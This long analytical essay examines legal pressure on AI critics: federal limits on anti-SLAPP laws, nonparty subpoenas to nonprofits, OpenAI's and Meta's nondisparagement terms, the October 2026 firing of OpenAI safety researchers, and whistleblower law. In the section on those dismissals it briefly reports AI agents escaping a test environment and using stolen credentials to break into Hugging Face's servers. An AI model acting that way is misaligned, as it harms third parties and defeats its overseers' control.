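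The Ninth Circuit has allowed California's anti-SLAPP motion in federal court since 1999, but has gradually removed parts of it. Judges apply the ordinary motion-to-dismiss test if the defendant argues that a claim is legally defective, and the summary judgment test if the defendant challenges the evidence. Federal courts in the circuit also no longer apply the automatic pause on discovery or the 60-day deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Anti-SLAPP Law Takes a Hit in Supreme Court Ruling* (2026). By 2025, the motion's main remaining benefits for defendants were legal fees and an immediate appeal.

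In *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ended immediate appeals from denials of anti-SLAPP motions. The case began with a dispute over parking outside a San Diego pizza shop. The owner of a marketing company sued the shop, which countersued, alleging that the company had paid its employees to post more than a hundred bad reviews. The company filed an anti-SLAPP motion against the countersuit, lost, and appealed.

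All 11 judges who heard the case agreed that the appeal had to wait. Federal appeals courts normally review only finished cases, with an exception for rulings that are completely separate from the merits and that they could not effectively review later. Chief Judge Murguia wrote that a ruling on whether a plaintiff will probably win is not separate from the merits, and that a defendant can still appeal after the final judgment and recover fees for a successful challenge. The trial judge can also agree to send a question to the appeals court early. Murguia acknowledged that it may be unfair to make someone defend against a meritless case through trial, but did not think this justified an exception. A large company can tolerate a late appeal, but a two-person charity may have closed by then.

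The court assumed, without deciding, that California's anti-SLAPP law applies in federal court. Judge Bress and three others would have held that it does not, and Bress called the circuit's approach a "misguided experiment". Judge Bennett, joined by one colleague, replied that a right to legal fees is substantive and that without it plaintiffs would have a strong incentive to sue in federal court. Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025), media lawyers who had filed a brief in the case, wrote in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* that the ruling preserved the law in federal cases "for now".

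Three months later, the Supreme Court strengthened Bress's position in *Berk v. Choy*. A Delaware law required patients suing for malpractice to file a sworn statement from a medical expert. The justices held on 20 January 2026 that this requirement could not apply in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Procedure at the Supreme Court* (2026). Rule 8 requires only "a short and plain statement of the claim", so a plaintiff does not need evidence when filing the complaint. A valid federal rule that covers the question applies even if the state law is substantive.

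Mwafulirwa argues in *The Whimper (Almost) No One Heard Coming* that the same reasoning probably keeps anti-SLAPP laws out of federal court, because they too demand evidence at the start and restrict discovery that the federal rules would allow. The argument is persuasive about early evidence and discovery but less so about fees, because, as Bennett had pointed out, neither Rule 12 nor the summary judgment rule determines who pays them when a court dismisses a meritless suit over speech. It also has less force against a law like Washington's, which borrows tests that federal judges already use.

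Even defendants who win now find it hard to predict whether they will recover their legal fees. In 2026, federal judges dismissed defamation claims brought by Kash Patel and claims brought against the television host John Oliver, but refused to award fees under New York's anti-SLAPP law, according to the Media Law Resource Center's *Anti-SLAPP*. The New York Times got around this by suing for its fees in state court after winning its federal case. That precedent is useful, but a small nonprofit would have to find a lawyer for a second lawsuit.

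The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. On 15 June 2026 it declined to hear Gopher Media, according to Mealey's *U.S. High Court Won't Review Dismissal Of Appeal* (2026). In October it turned away another petition, *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al* (2026). Cornelia, a YouTube critic of self-styled gurus, had published interviews about a "wealth" coach whose clients paid $60,000 or more. The coach sued, and Cornelia won. But Schnitzer, Randazza and colleagues (2026), in *Brief in Opposition of Respondents*, told the justices that no court had yet awarded any fees, more than five years after the videos appeared. Fee-shifting can repay a critic who lasts that long, but it does not fund the defense in the meantime.

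Plaintiffs who expect an anti-SLAPP motion may now prefer to file in federal court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again*. A frontier developer suing a critic in another state can usually file there.

### Congress and the European Union

A federal anti-SLAPP law would solve this problem, because federal courts would have to apply it whatever state the critic lived in. Congress has never passed one. Members introduced bills in 2015, 2022 and 2024, the last with sponsors from both parties, but all three lapsed.

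The European Union has gone further with a directive of April 2024, which gave member states until 7 May 2026 to put its protections into national law. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the plaintiff must show that a claim has some foundation. Courts can also make the plaintiff put up money in advance for the defendant's costs, and penalise those who bring abusive suits.

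The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, but this is a broad category. It would include a California developer's lawsuit against a Berlin nonprofit in a German court. If the developer brought an abusive case in California instead, the nonprofit could seek compensation in Germany for the cost of the case, and European courts would have to refuse to enforce the resulting judgment. These protections depend on national legislation, since a directive does not by itself bind a private company. A critic in a country that missed the deadline to pass that legislation may have to wait for the protections to apply.

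### Why these laws don't cover subpoenas

California's law applies to a "cause of action against a person", and the directive also covers claims against speakers. A nonparty subpoena makes no claim against the person who receives it. OpenAI did not accuse Encode of breaking any law, so a judge had no claim to strike and no probability of winning to assess.

The Texas Court of Appeals has refused to apply the state's anti-SLAPP law to subpoenas served on people outside a lawsuit. In *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. v. Highland Capital Management, L.P* (2018), the publisher of the Wall Street Journal tried to use the law to dismiss a subpoena from an investment firm. The motion failed because a subpoena to a third party is not a "legal action" under the law. The Texas Civil Justice League describes a later case in which the court reached the same conclusion, reasoning that people would otherwise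 file endless motions attacking discovery requests, when the law was meant to get rid of meritless lawsuits quickly and cheaply. In *Wetmore v. Bresnen* (2019), another person outside a lawsuit lost an anti-SLAPP motion against both a subpoena and the motion to compel that followed it.

These rulings seem to read the law correctly, but it is odd that a newspaper facing a weak libel suit in Texas can ask for early dismissal, yet has no similarly quick remedy when someone only wants its documents.

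### The exceptions, and whether they would have helped

A few places offer some protection against subpoenas, mostly to protect anonymous speakers. In a typical case, a company sues an unknown blogger and then subpoenas the website for the blogger's name. The company may drop the suit once it has the name.

The D.C. Council's *Special motion to quash* targets this tactic. It lets a person challenge a demand for their "personal identifying information" if the claim behind the demand arises from advocacy on an issue of public interest. The court must then quash the subpoena unless the sender shows the claim is likely to succeed.

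In 2008 California's legislature instead passed a separate fee rule, as Techdirt's *How Civil Subpoenas Are Used To Unmask Online Speakers* explains. It was responding to a case in which a rabbi suing in another state obtained subpoenas to make Google identify several bloggers. The bloggers won fees under the anti-SLAPP law, but a California appeal court held that the law did not cover subpoenas supporting a lawsuit elsewhere, according to Public Citizen, a consumer rights group.

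California law entitles speakers who defeat a subpoena for their identity to legal fees, but only under certain conditions. The subpoena must come from a California court for a case pending elsewhere, and it must ask an internet company to identify someone whose online speech led to the lawsuit. The sender must also have failed to show even a basic case. The rule can be effective when it applies. In *Roe v. Halbig* (2018), a California Court of Appeal case, the trial court had awarded an anonymous blogger $22,000 in fees even though the plaintiff had already withdrawn the subpoena.

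Anti-SLAPP laws would have done little for the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. The D.C. motion looks the most promising, since Calvin received his subpoena at home in Washington and OpenAI wanted the names of Encode's donors. But the motion protects identities, so it would not have covered most of the contents of Encode's emails about SB 53 or its files on OpenAI's structure. It also requires the underlying claim to arise from advocacy. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk were partly about his public statements, which might be enough, and partly about a takeover bid, which probably would not be.

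A more basic obstacle is that OpenAI's subpoenas came from a federal case, and Rule 45 already determines when a federal court must quash a subpoena. In 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply D.C.'s main anti-SLAPP motion in federal court, so it would probably have treated the motion to quash the same way.

California's fee rule fits even less well because OpenAI sent federal subpoenas to the nonprofits themselves, not state subpoenas to internet companies, and the critics had signed their own names. A more general provision, the California Legislature's *Section 1987.2* (2019), lets a judge award fees when a subpoena's demands are oppressive. Encode could have made a decent argument under it if Musk had sued OpenAI in a California state court and the subpoena dispute had stayed there. Virginia's law also allows fees when a court quashes a subpoena under it, but it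 is a state law too.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has tried to use an ordinary anti-SLAPP law against a nonparty subpoena. An attorney general had subpoenaed its communications about climate change and its relationship with ExxonMobil. The demand resembled OpenAI's in seeking internal messages about policy and evidence of ties to a company. The institute's *Subpoenas and SLAPP Motions to Dismiss* recounts that the think tank filed a motion under D.C.'s law, which raised the question of whether such a subpoena counts as a claim. D.C.'s definition of a claim includes court filings that request relief, which gives some support to the argument that a subpoena counts, but a subpoena requests evidence. A Texas court would almost certainly reject the argument.

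### One watchdog and three kinds of legal trouble

Much depends on how a company pursues a critic, as a hypothetical case shows. Someone in Tulsa, Oklahoma, runs a one-person newsletter about AI safety. The newsletter reports, based on a former employee's account, that a California developer released a model before finishing the tests it had promised. The developer says the report is false.

Suppose the developer sues the writer for defamation in an Oklahoma state court. Oklahoma's anti-SLAPP law covers suits over speech on matters of public concern, which include "health and safety", so the writer can easily show that the law applies. The developer must then offer "clear and specific evidence" for every part of its claim. Its test records might prove that the story was wrong, but a large AI company probably counts as a public figure, so it would also need evidence about the writer's state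 of mind. It would struggle to get any while discovery is on hold. The writer has a good chance of winning an early dismissal and legal fees, and can appeal at once if the court denies the motion to dismiss.

The developer can avoid nearly all of this by filing the same complaint in the federal court in Tulsa. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, refused in 2018 to apply New Mexico's anti-SLAPP law, and Mwafulirwa expects *Berk* to bar Oklahoma's from federal court too. The writer can still file an ordinary motion to dismiss, and the judge can penalise a baseless suit. But at that stage the judge has to accept the developer's factual allegations. If they make it plausible that the writer knew the truth, the case moves to discovery and the writer starts paying for it.

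Suppose instead that the developer, while litigating against a competitor in federal court in California, subpoenas the newsletter for every message it has exchanged with the developer's former employees. Oklahoma's anti-SLAPP law does not help, because nobody has made a claim against the writer. The writer can still object in writing under Rule 45 and, if the dispute reaches a judge, assert associational privilege. The writer would not owe damages but could have to reveal the source's name. A developer that wanted the name might do better with this subpoena than with a defamation suit in state court, where the anti-SLAPP motion would halt discovery.

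Finally, the developer might identify the source and pursue them instead of the writer. The source's employment contract sends disputes to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. In arbitration, the developer accuses the source of breaking a confidentiality agreement. In court, the source could at least have tried an anti-SLAPP motion. The National Law Review notes that these laws can help employees whose employers sue them for public criticism. But California's and Oklahoma's laws set out motions for lawsuits in court and don't mention arbitration. An arbitrator might consider dismissing the case early, but the source would have no clear right to an early dismissal or to a pause in the exchange of evidence.

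The writer is not a party to the arbitration and may not know about it. The newsletter receives no legal documents, but it can still lose the source its reporting relied on.

### Objections to anti-SLAPP laws

The main objection to anti-SLAPP laws is that they can block honest plaintiffs. Someone harmed by a false report may need the writer's notes and messages to prove that the writer knew it was false, but the writer can file an anti-SLAPP motion before the plaintiff gets them. The fee rule adds to the risk, because a small company that sues a reckless critic and narrowly loses the motion has to pay the critic's lawyers as well as its own.

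This is a serious problem for badly drafted laws, as the Washington court recognised. Better laws reduce it. California judges can allow targeted discovery for good cause, a claim needs only minimal merit to survive, and the uniform act leaves real factual disputes to a jury. About half of the suits that First Amendment Watch counted had not ended in dismissal, so the laws do not stop everyone who sues over speech. But the fee rule will always deter some people with reasonable claims, and a legislature has to decide whether the suits it prevents justify that.

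A second complaint is that powerful people and companies use anti-SLAPP motions too. In *Defendants' Special Motion to Dismiss Under the District of Columbia Anti-SLAPP Act* (2021), Facebook and several executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, asked a court to throw out a lawsuit by Muslim Advocates, a civil rights nonprofit that had accused them of misleading people about how Facebook removed hateful content. Donald Trump invoked Pennsylvania's new anti-SLAPP law as the defendant in *Salaam v. Trump*, but a federal judge held in June 2025 that it did not apply in federal court (Media Law Resource Center, 2025). An AI developer could file a similar motion if a nonprofit sued it for exaggerating the safety of its models.

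A law protecting speech can't very well exclude speakers because they are rich, but legislatures can exclude certain kinds of lawsuit, and some have. California's law generally doesn't apply to suits brought solely in the public interest, and the uniform act exempts claims against a business over what it said to sell its products. A nonprofit suing over a developer's advertising would have a good argument that either exception applies. *Who benefits from Texas's anti-SLAPP law?*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, found that individual Texans relied on their state's law the most. The committee campaigns for such laws, but its finding makes it harder to argue that they mainly serve corporations.

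Immediate appeals also cause delay. The pizza shop in Gopher Media argued that defendants could abuse them to stall a case, and its opponent was a company accused of organising fake reviews. The Ninth Circuit's ruling fixes that problem in federal court but hurts defendants with a good case and little money. A faster appeal would have been a better compromise, but only a legislature or a rules committee could provide one.

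### Closing the subpoena gap

Recent proposals on subpoenas have focused on the government's use of them. California's SB 957 would create remedies against administrative subpoenas, which officials issue without a judge's approval, when immigration officers and others use them to identify people on social media. The state senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 957* (2026). A bill that Senator Wyden's office (2026) announced in May would restrict federal agencies' use of similar demands. Neither bill is aimed at private companies that subpoena their critics through lawsuits.

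Letting anyone who receives a subpoena about their advocacy file an anti-SLAPP motion would be the simplest way to cover such companies, but the usual test would not work well. Under the D.C. approach, the subpoena's sender wins by showing that its underlying claim is likely to succeed. OpenAI could have had a strong case against Musk without needing Encode's emails about SB 53.

A better rule would require the sender to show why it needs each kind of material, much as the *Perry* test already does for protected internal communications. A sender that refused to narrow a demand would have to pay the recipient's legal fees if a judge then rejected the demand. This would partly address the Texas court's worry about endless motions, because a sender could avoid the dispute by asking for less. OpenAI could still have asked its most defensible question, whether Musk was a funder. In a written comment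 that Fortune quoted, Johnston said the answer would have been a simple "man I wish" if OpenAI had asked only that.

States could adopt this rule only for their own courts. After *Berk*, a state law that changed the standard for quashing a federal subpoena would have little chance of surviving, because Rule 45 already sets one. Congress or the committees that write the federal rules would have to make the change. Until they do, a company with a case in federal court can send its critics the same broad demands, and none of these laws will prevent it.

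## Contracts and dismissals that keep insiders quiet

A company needs a court's help to force an outsider to hand over files, but it can restrict its own employees by contract, and it can fire them. Both affect outside scrutiny because watchdogs get much of their information from current and former employees of frontier developers. Some restrictions are necessary, such as those that stop staff from publishing model designs, but others do little except protect the company's reputation.

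### Criticism and disclosure

Nondisparagement clauses bar criticism, even if it discloses nothing. A former safety researcher may break one by saying on a podcast that a developer's leaders are reckless. Confidentiality agreements bar disclosure, so the researcher may break one just by telling a friend how many chips the developer used to train its latest model. Useful criticism often involves disclosure too. A claim that a company rushes its safety tests is more convincing with an example, which is usually confidential.

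Confidentiality clauses are much easier to justify than nondisparagement clauses. Competitors and hackers would pay a great deal for a developer's training methods or a list of its security weaknesses, and safety staff often know about both. A nondisparagement clause protects only the company's reputation, which defamation law already protects against false statements. Such a clause can make sense at the end of a bitter dispute, when both sides agree to stop attacking each other and the employee gets something in return, but it is much harder to defend as a routine condition for everyone who leaves.

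Watchdogs depend on people bound by both kinds of contract term, such as the former employees whose conversations OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project would have exposed. These people may have seen things that no published document would show, such as a manager cutting a safety test short.

A nondisparagement clause also distorts what outsiders hear. If only contented former employees can speak freely, a company will look better than it is. When the clause is secret, nobody can correct for the distortion. A former employee who now advises a government might speak mildly about a developer out of real respect or because of a contract, and the officials listening could not tell which.

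### OpenAI's exit agreements

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. *openai exodus*, a round-up of the departures, listed them among the safety researchers known to have left in the previous six months. Most of the others had said little about why they left. Days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise it. She then published documents that showed how the company did this.

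OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", a form of equity that entitled them to a share of its profits. Employees earned, or vested, these units by working there for a set time, and would normally expect to keep them after leaving. But the units' legal documents gave OpenAI broad power to cancel them. In a letter to departing employees, OpenAI said that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

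Releases like this are common. The person leaving gives up the right to sue, usually in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI's release also contained a nondisparagement clause with no time limit, and in return the employee got equity they had already earned. In two cases Piper reviewed, the employee had only seven days to sign the paperwork. When one former employee held out and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and warned that people who did not sign might be unable to sell their units. This threat was serious because OpenAI was not publicly traded and its staff could sell only at events the company organised.

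The terms stayed hidden for years because anyone who signed also promised not to reveal the agreement. Signatories could not warn colleagues or tell journalists why they had no comment. Someone who had refused to sign was the first to describe the arrangement openly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. He refused to sign the exit agreement and said so on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was most of his family's wealth.

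Altman responded on X the day after Piper's first article. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it but should have. Piper then reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed the documents that gave OpenAI power over the units. His signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, though it does not prove he knew what the provision said, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. Jason Kwon, who later defended OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, told colleagues that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for the delay.

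OpenAI withdrew most of the arrangement within weeks but kept the duty of confidentiality. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. In June it said that current and former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms.

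If OpenAI never took back anyone's equity, as Altman said, then the agreement kept former employees quiet only because they feared losing it. A court might well have refused to enforce an employee's promise of lifelong silence in exchange for equity they already owned. But finding out would have meant hiring a lawyer and risking a large part of one's savings, which few people would do to make a critical remark. Outsiders cannot know how many former employees held back or what they would have said.

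In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked developers to stop using nondisparagement clauses to restrict criticism about risks, and to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

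Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers looking for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed that it had run an early test in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The signatories were still bound by confidentiality, so the lack of other examples is only weak evidence that they had none.

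### Anthropic's severance terms and Meta's arbitration

Anthropic had also used nondisparagement clauses, though the people who signed them had less to lose. In July 2024, after a LessWrong user accused the company of having secret agreements like OpenAI's, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the site that Anthropic had included the clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had started removing them in June, and now recognised that using them routinely conflicted with its mission. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns.

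The difference over equity matters because OpenAI's employees stood to lose pay they had already earned, while someone who turns down severance loses an offer. But McCandlish also acknowledged that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, so outsiders could have been misled in much the same way. The promise also covered only safety concerns, so a former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying would have had to decide whether that counted.

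Neither company is known to have taken a former employee to court or arbitration over one of these clauses, but Meta has taken one to arbitration. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, signed a severance agreement with a nondisparagement clause when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused Facebook's leaders of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

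Meta filed for emergency arbitration a few days before Wynn-Williams's book was published. The arbitrator found that she had probably broken her agreement and ordered her to stop promoting the book, stop making disparaging remarks and, as far as she could, stop the book's distribution. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true, because a nondisparagement clause applies even to true statements. Since the dispute was in arbitration, she had no clear way to use an anti-SLAPP law.

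The order did not bind her publisher, which had never signed anything with Meta, and the book became a bestseller, probably helped by the publicity. But Meta largely succeeded in silencing the author, who could not give interviews about the book, answer Meta's criticisms in public or appear at readings. She did testify to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025, where she said that Meta's openly available Llama models had helped China develop its own AI. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality".

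The agreement set damages of $50,000 for each breach. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons that Meta was pushing Wynn-Williams towards bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had not had to pay anything under the agreement. The interim order was then still in force, six months after the arbitrator issued it, and there was no final decision on whether she had broken the contract.

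Meta can reasonably argue that she accepted money in exchange for a promise and then broke it. Courts and arbitrators routinely enforce such bargains, and companies would pay less severance if they didn't. The argument is less convincing when the promise covers matters of strong public interest, because the public was not a party to the bargain. The case concerns Meta's history in social media more than its AI, but former employees of any AI developer can now see how a company might enforce such a promise, and that a damages clause can frighten someone before any damages are collected.

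### The dismissals of October 2026

By 2026 OpenAI no longer relied on nondisparagement clauses, but it could still fire people for mishandling information. It dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October.

Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked the evaluator METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team.

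OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

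According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected leaks of model designs, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company has good reason to be strict about secrets after such a scare.

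The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a September article in The Information about designs that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work, since they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. They also said that, as far as they knew, none of them had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

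The three gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says he followed OpenAI's policies as they then stood, but also that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and catch bad behaviour. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as Koch and two co-authors reported. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
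- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she said its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident, according to the letter, and told the executive within minutes.

These accounts are consistent with OpenAI punishing people for being too open with outside safety groups, but they don't prove it. They come from the people OpenAI fired. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, and Wang's case, by her account, had nothing to do with evaluators. The letter also describes the rules as unsettled, which leaves room for honest disagreement. Someone could remove everything they considered sensitive from a document and still share something the company wanted to keep secret.

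OpenAI's account is also hard to assess, because the company has never said publicly what the three disclosed, possibly for legal or security reasons. The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence either way. Many people in the industry use them for privacy, but they also prevent an employer from checking later what an employee sent.

OpenAI's messages to METR and its record of the investigation would help settle the matter. If Korbak sent METR model designs unrelated to the Hugging Face incident, the charge would look much stronger. If he sent logs METR had asked for, it would be hard to see why OpenAI had appointed him as a contact.

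Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become "afraid to speak", and that if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, nobody could tell what was allowed. This is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can avoid being dismissed too only by talking to outsiders less. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators, as the letter asked.

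The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the firings to end or restrict METR's work. OpenAI did not do so, at least not openly, and in November it announced agreements with four groups, including METR.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin reports that the lawmakers wanted to know what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Unlike a committee subpoena, the letter does not oblige OpenAI to answer.

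The dispute has a close precedent at OpenAI. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner. By Aschenbrenner's account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers. He said the company told him it was firing him instead of giving him a warning because of a security memo he had sent to board members. OpenAI later denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal.

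In January 2026 OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues count the case as part of a pattern. It may be, but safety staff at OpenAI raise concerns all the time, so some of those it fires for ordinary reasons will have raised one recently. Sayidali and colleagues argue more persuasively that an employee in this position can hardly ever prove retaliation.

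### Which silencing terms the law limits

American law does not generally prohibit employers from making employees keep quiet. Most of the exceptions protect people who report crimes to the government. These exceptions often don't cover AI insiders, because the conduct that worries insiders may be lawful, and the people best able to understand their warning may work at a nonprofit rather than in government.

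| Law | What it limits | Lawful but dangerous conduct | Disclosure to a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Contracts or threats that impede reports to the securities regulator | Only if the company may have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors | Not covered |
| National Labor Relations Act | Terms that stop most non-managers from discussing working conditions | Only if it affects working conditions | Sometimes covered |
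| California's Silenced No More Act | Terms that hide unlawful acts at work | Not covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Contracts and retaliation that silence certain safety staff | Covered if the danger is catastrophic | Not covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Retaliation against AI workers, and contracts that waive their rights | Covered | Not covered |

The securities rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalise a company for the wording of a contract it has never enforced. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its policies protected the right to make such disclosures. The rule would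 help an employee who thinks a developer lied to investors about its safety tests, but not one who thinks only that the tests were inadequate.

Employees of listed companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal. It bars retaliation against people who report suspected fraud to a superior, a federal agency or Congress. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the act did not protect two auditors who had gone to a newspaper. The same reasoning would apply to someone who went to The Midas Project.

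Of the federal laws in the table, only labour law can protect conversations with outsiders. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer may not even offer most workers a severance agreement with broad nondisparagement and confidentiality terms, because workers have a legal right to discuss their working conditions with each other and the public. An engineer could therefore tell a nonprofit about overwork on a safety team or the terms of an exit agreement, but the right does not cover the danger a model poses to strangers, because that is not a working condition. The law also excludes managers and supervisors, who often know the most, and a later board can overturn the ruling.

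California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, comes closest to a ban on secret exit terms. Under it, a separation agreement cannot stop a former employee from telling anyone, including a watchdog, about unlawful acts in the workplace. This covers anything the person has reasonable cause to believe is illegal, and any nondisparagement clause must state the exception. But an employer may still protect trade secrets and confidential information that do not involve such acts, and before 2026 hardly any law specified how AI developers had to test their models. SB 53 has made the older act somewhat more useful, because a developer that ignores its own published safety framework may now be breaking the law. A former employee would still have to argue that this counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace".

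SB 53 also has whistleblower provisions, which protect reports about some conduct that is lawful. A developer may not use a contract or a threat to stop a covered employee from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law also makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove, because once an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway.

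The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have no protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law does shift the burden of proof, so "illusion" is too strong, but most of a developer's staff could easily believe that it protects them when it does not.

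SB 53 also restricts its protection to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate. Korbak and Balesni probably did the kind of work the law covers. But if OpenAI fired them for what they told METR or Redwood Research, the law would not protect those conversations, however serious the danger they discussed. They would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warnings they had given their own managers.

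The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would cover contractors as well as employees. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. In August 2026 Congress was still considering all three.

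The bill would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and the person would not have to identify a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government agency beforehand. The bill would have protected that person, but it is unclear whether any current law would have. The bill would also void clauses that send whistleblower disputes to arbitration. Federal employees have worked under the same "substantial and specific" standard for decades, which weakens the objection that it is too vague for companies to follow.

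Even this bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employee's own superiors, not to nonprofits. A serious argument for this limit is that an agency can keep a trade secret, has some duty to the public and can order a company to act, while a nonprofit might publish whatever it receives or lose it to hackers. But an agency may have no one who understands the warning, or may be on good terms with the company. The Right to Warn letter's proposal for an independent organisation with relevant expertise would address both concerns, provided the organisation had to protect real secrets and the law protected people who used it.

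### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a developer face some of the same restrictions as its employees. In October 2026, Anthropic admitted six METR staff, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators station permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

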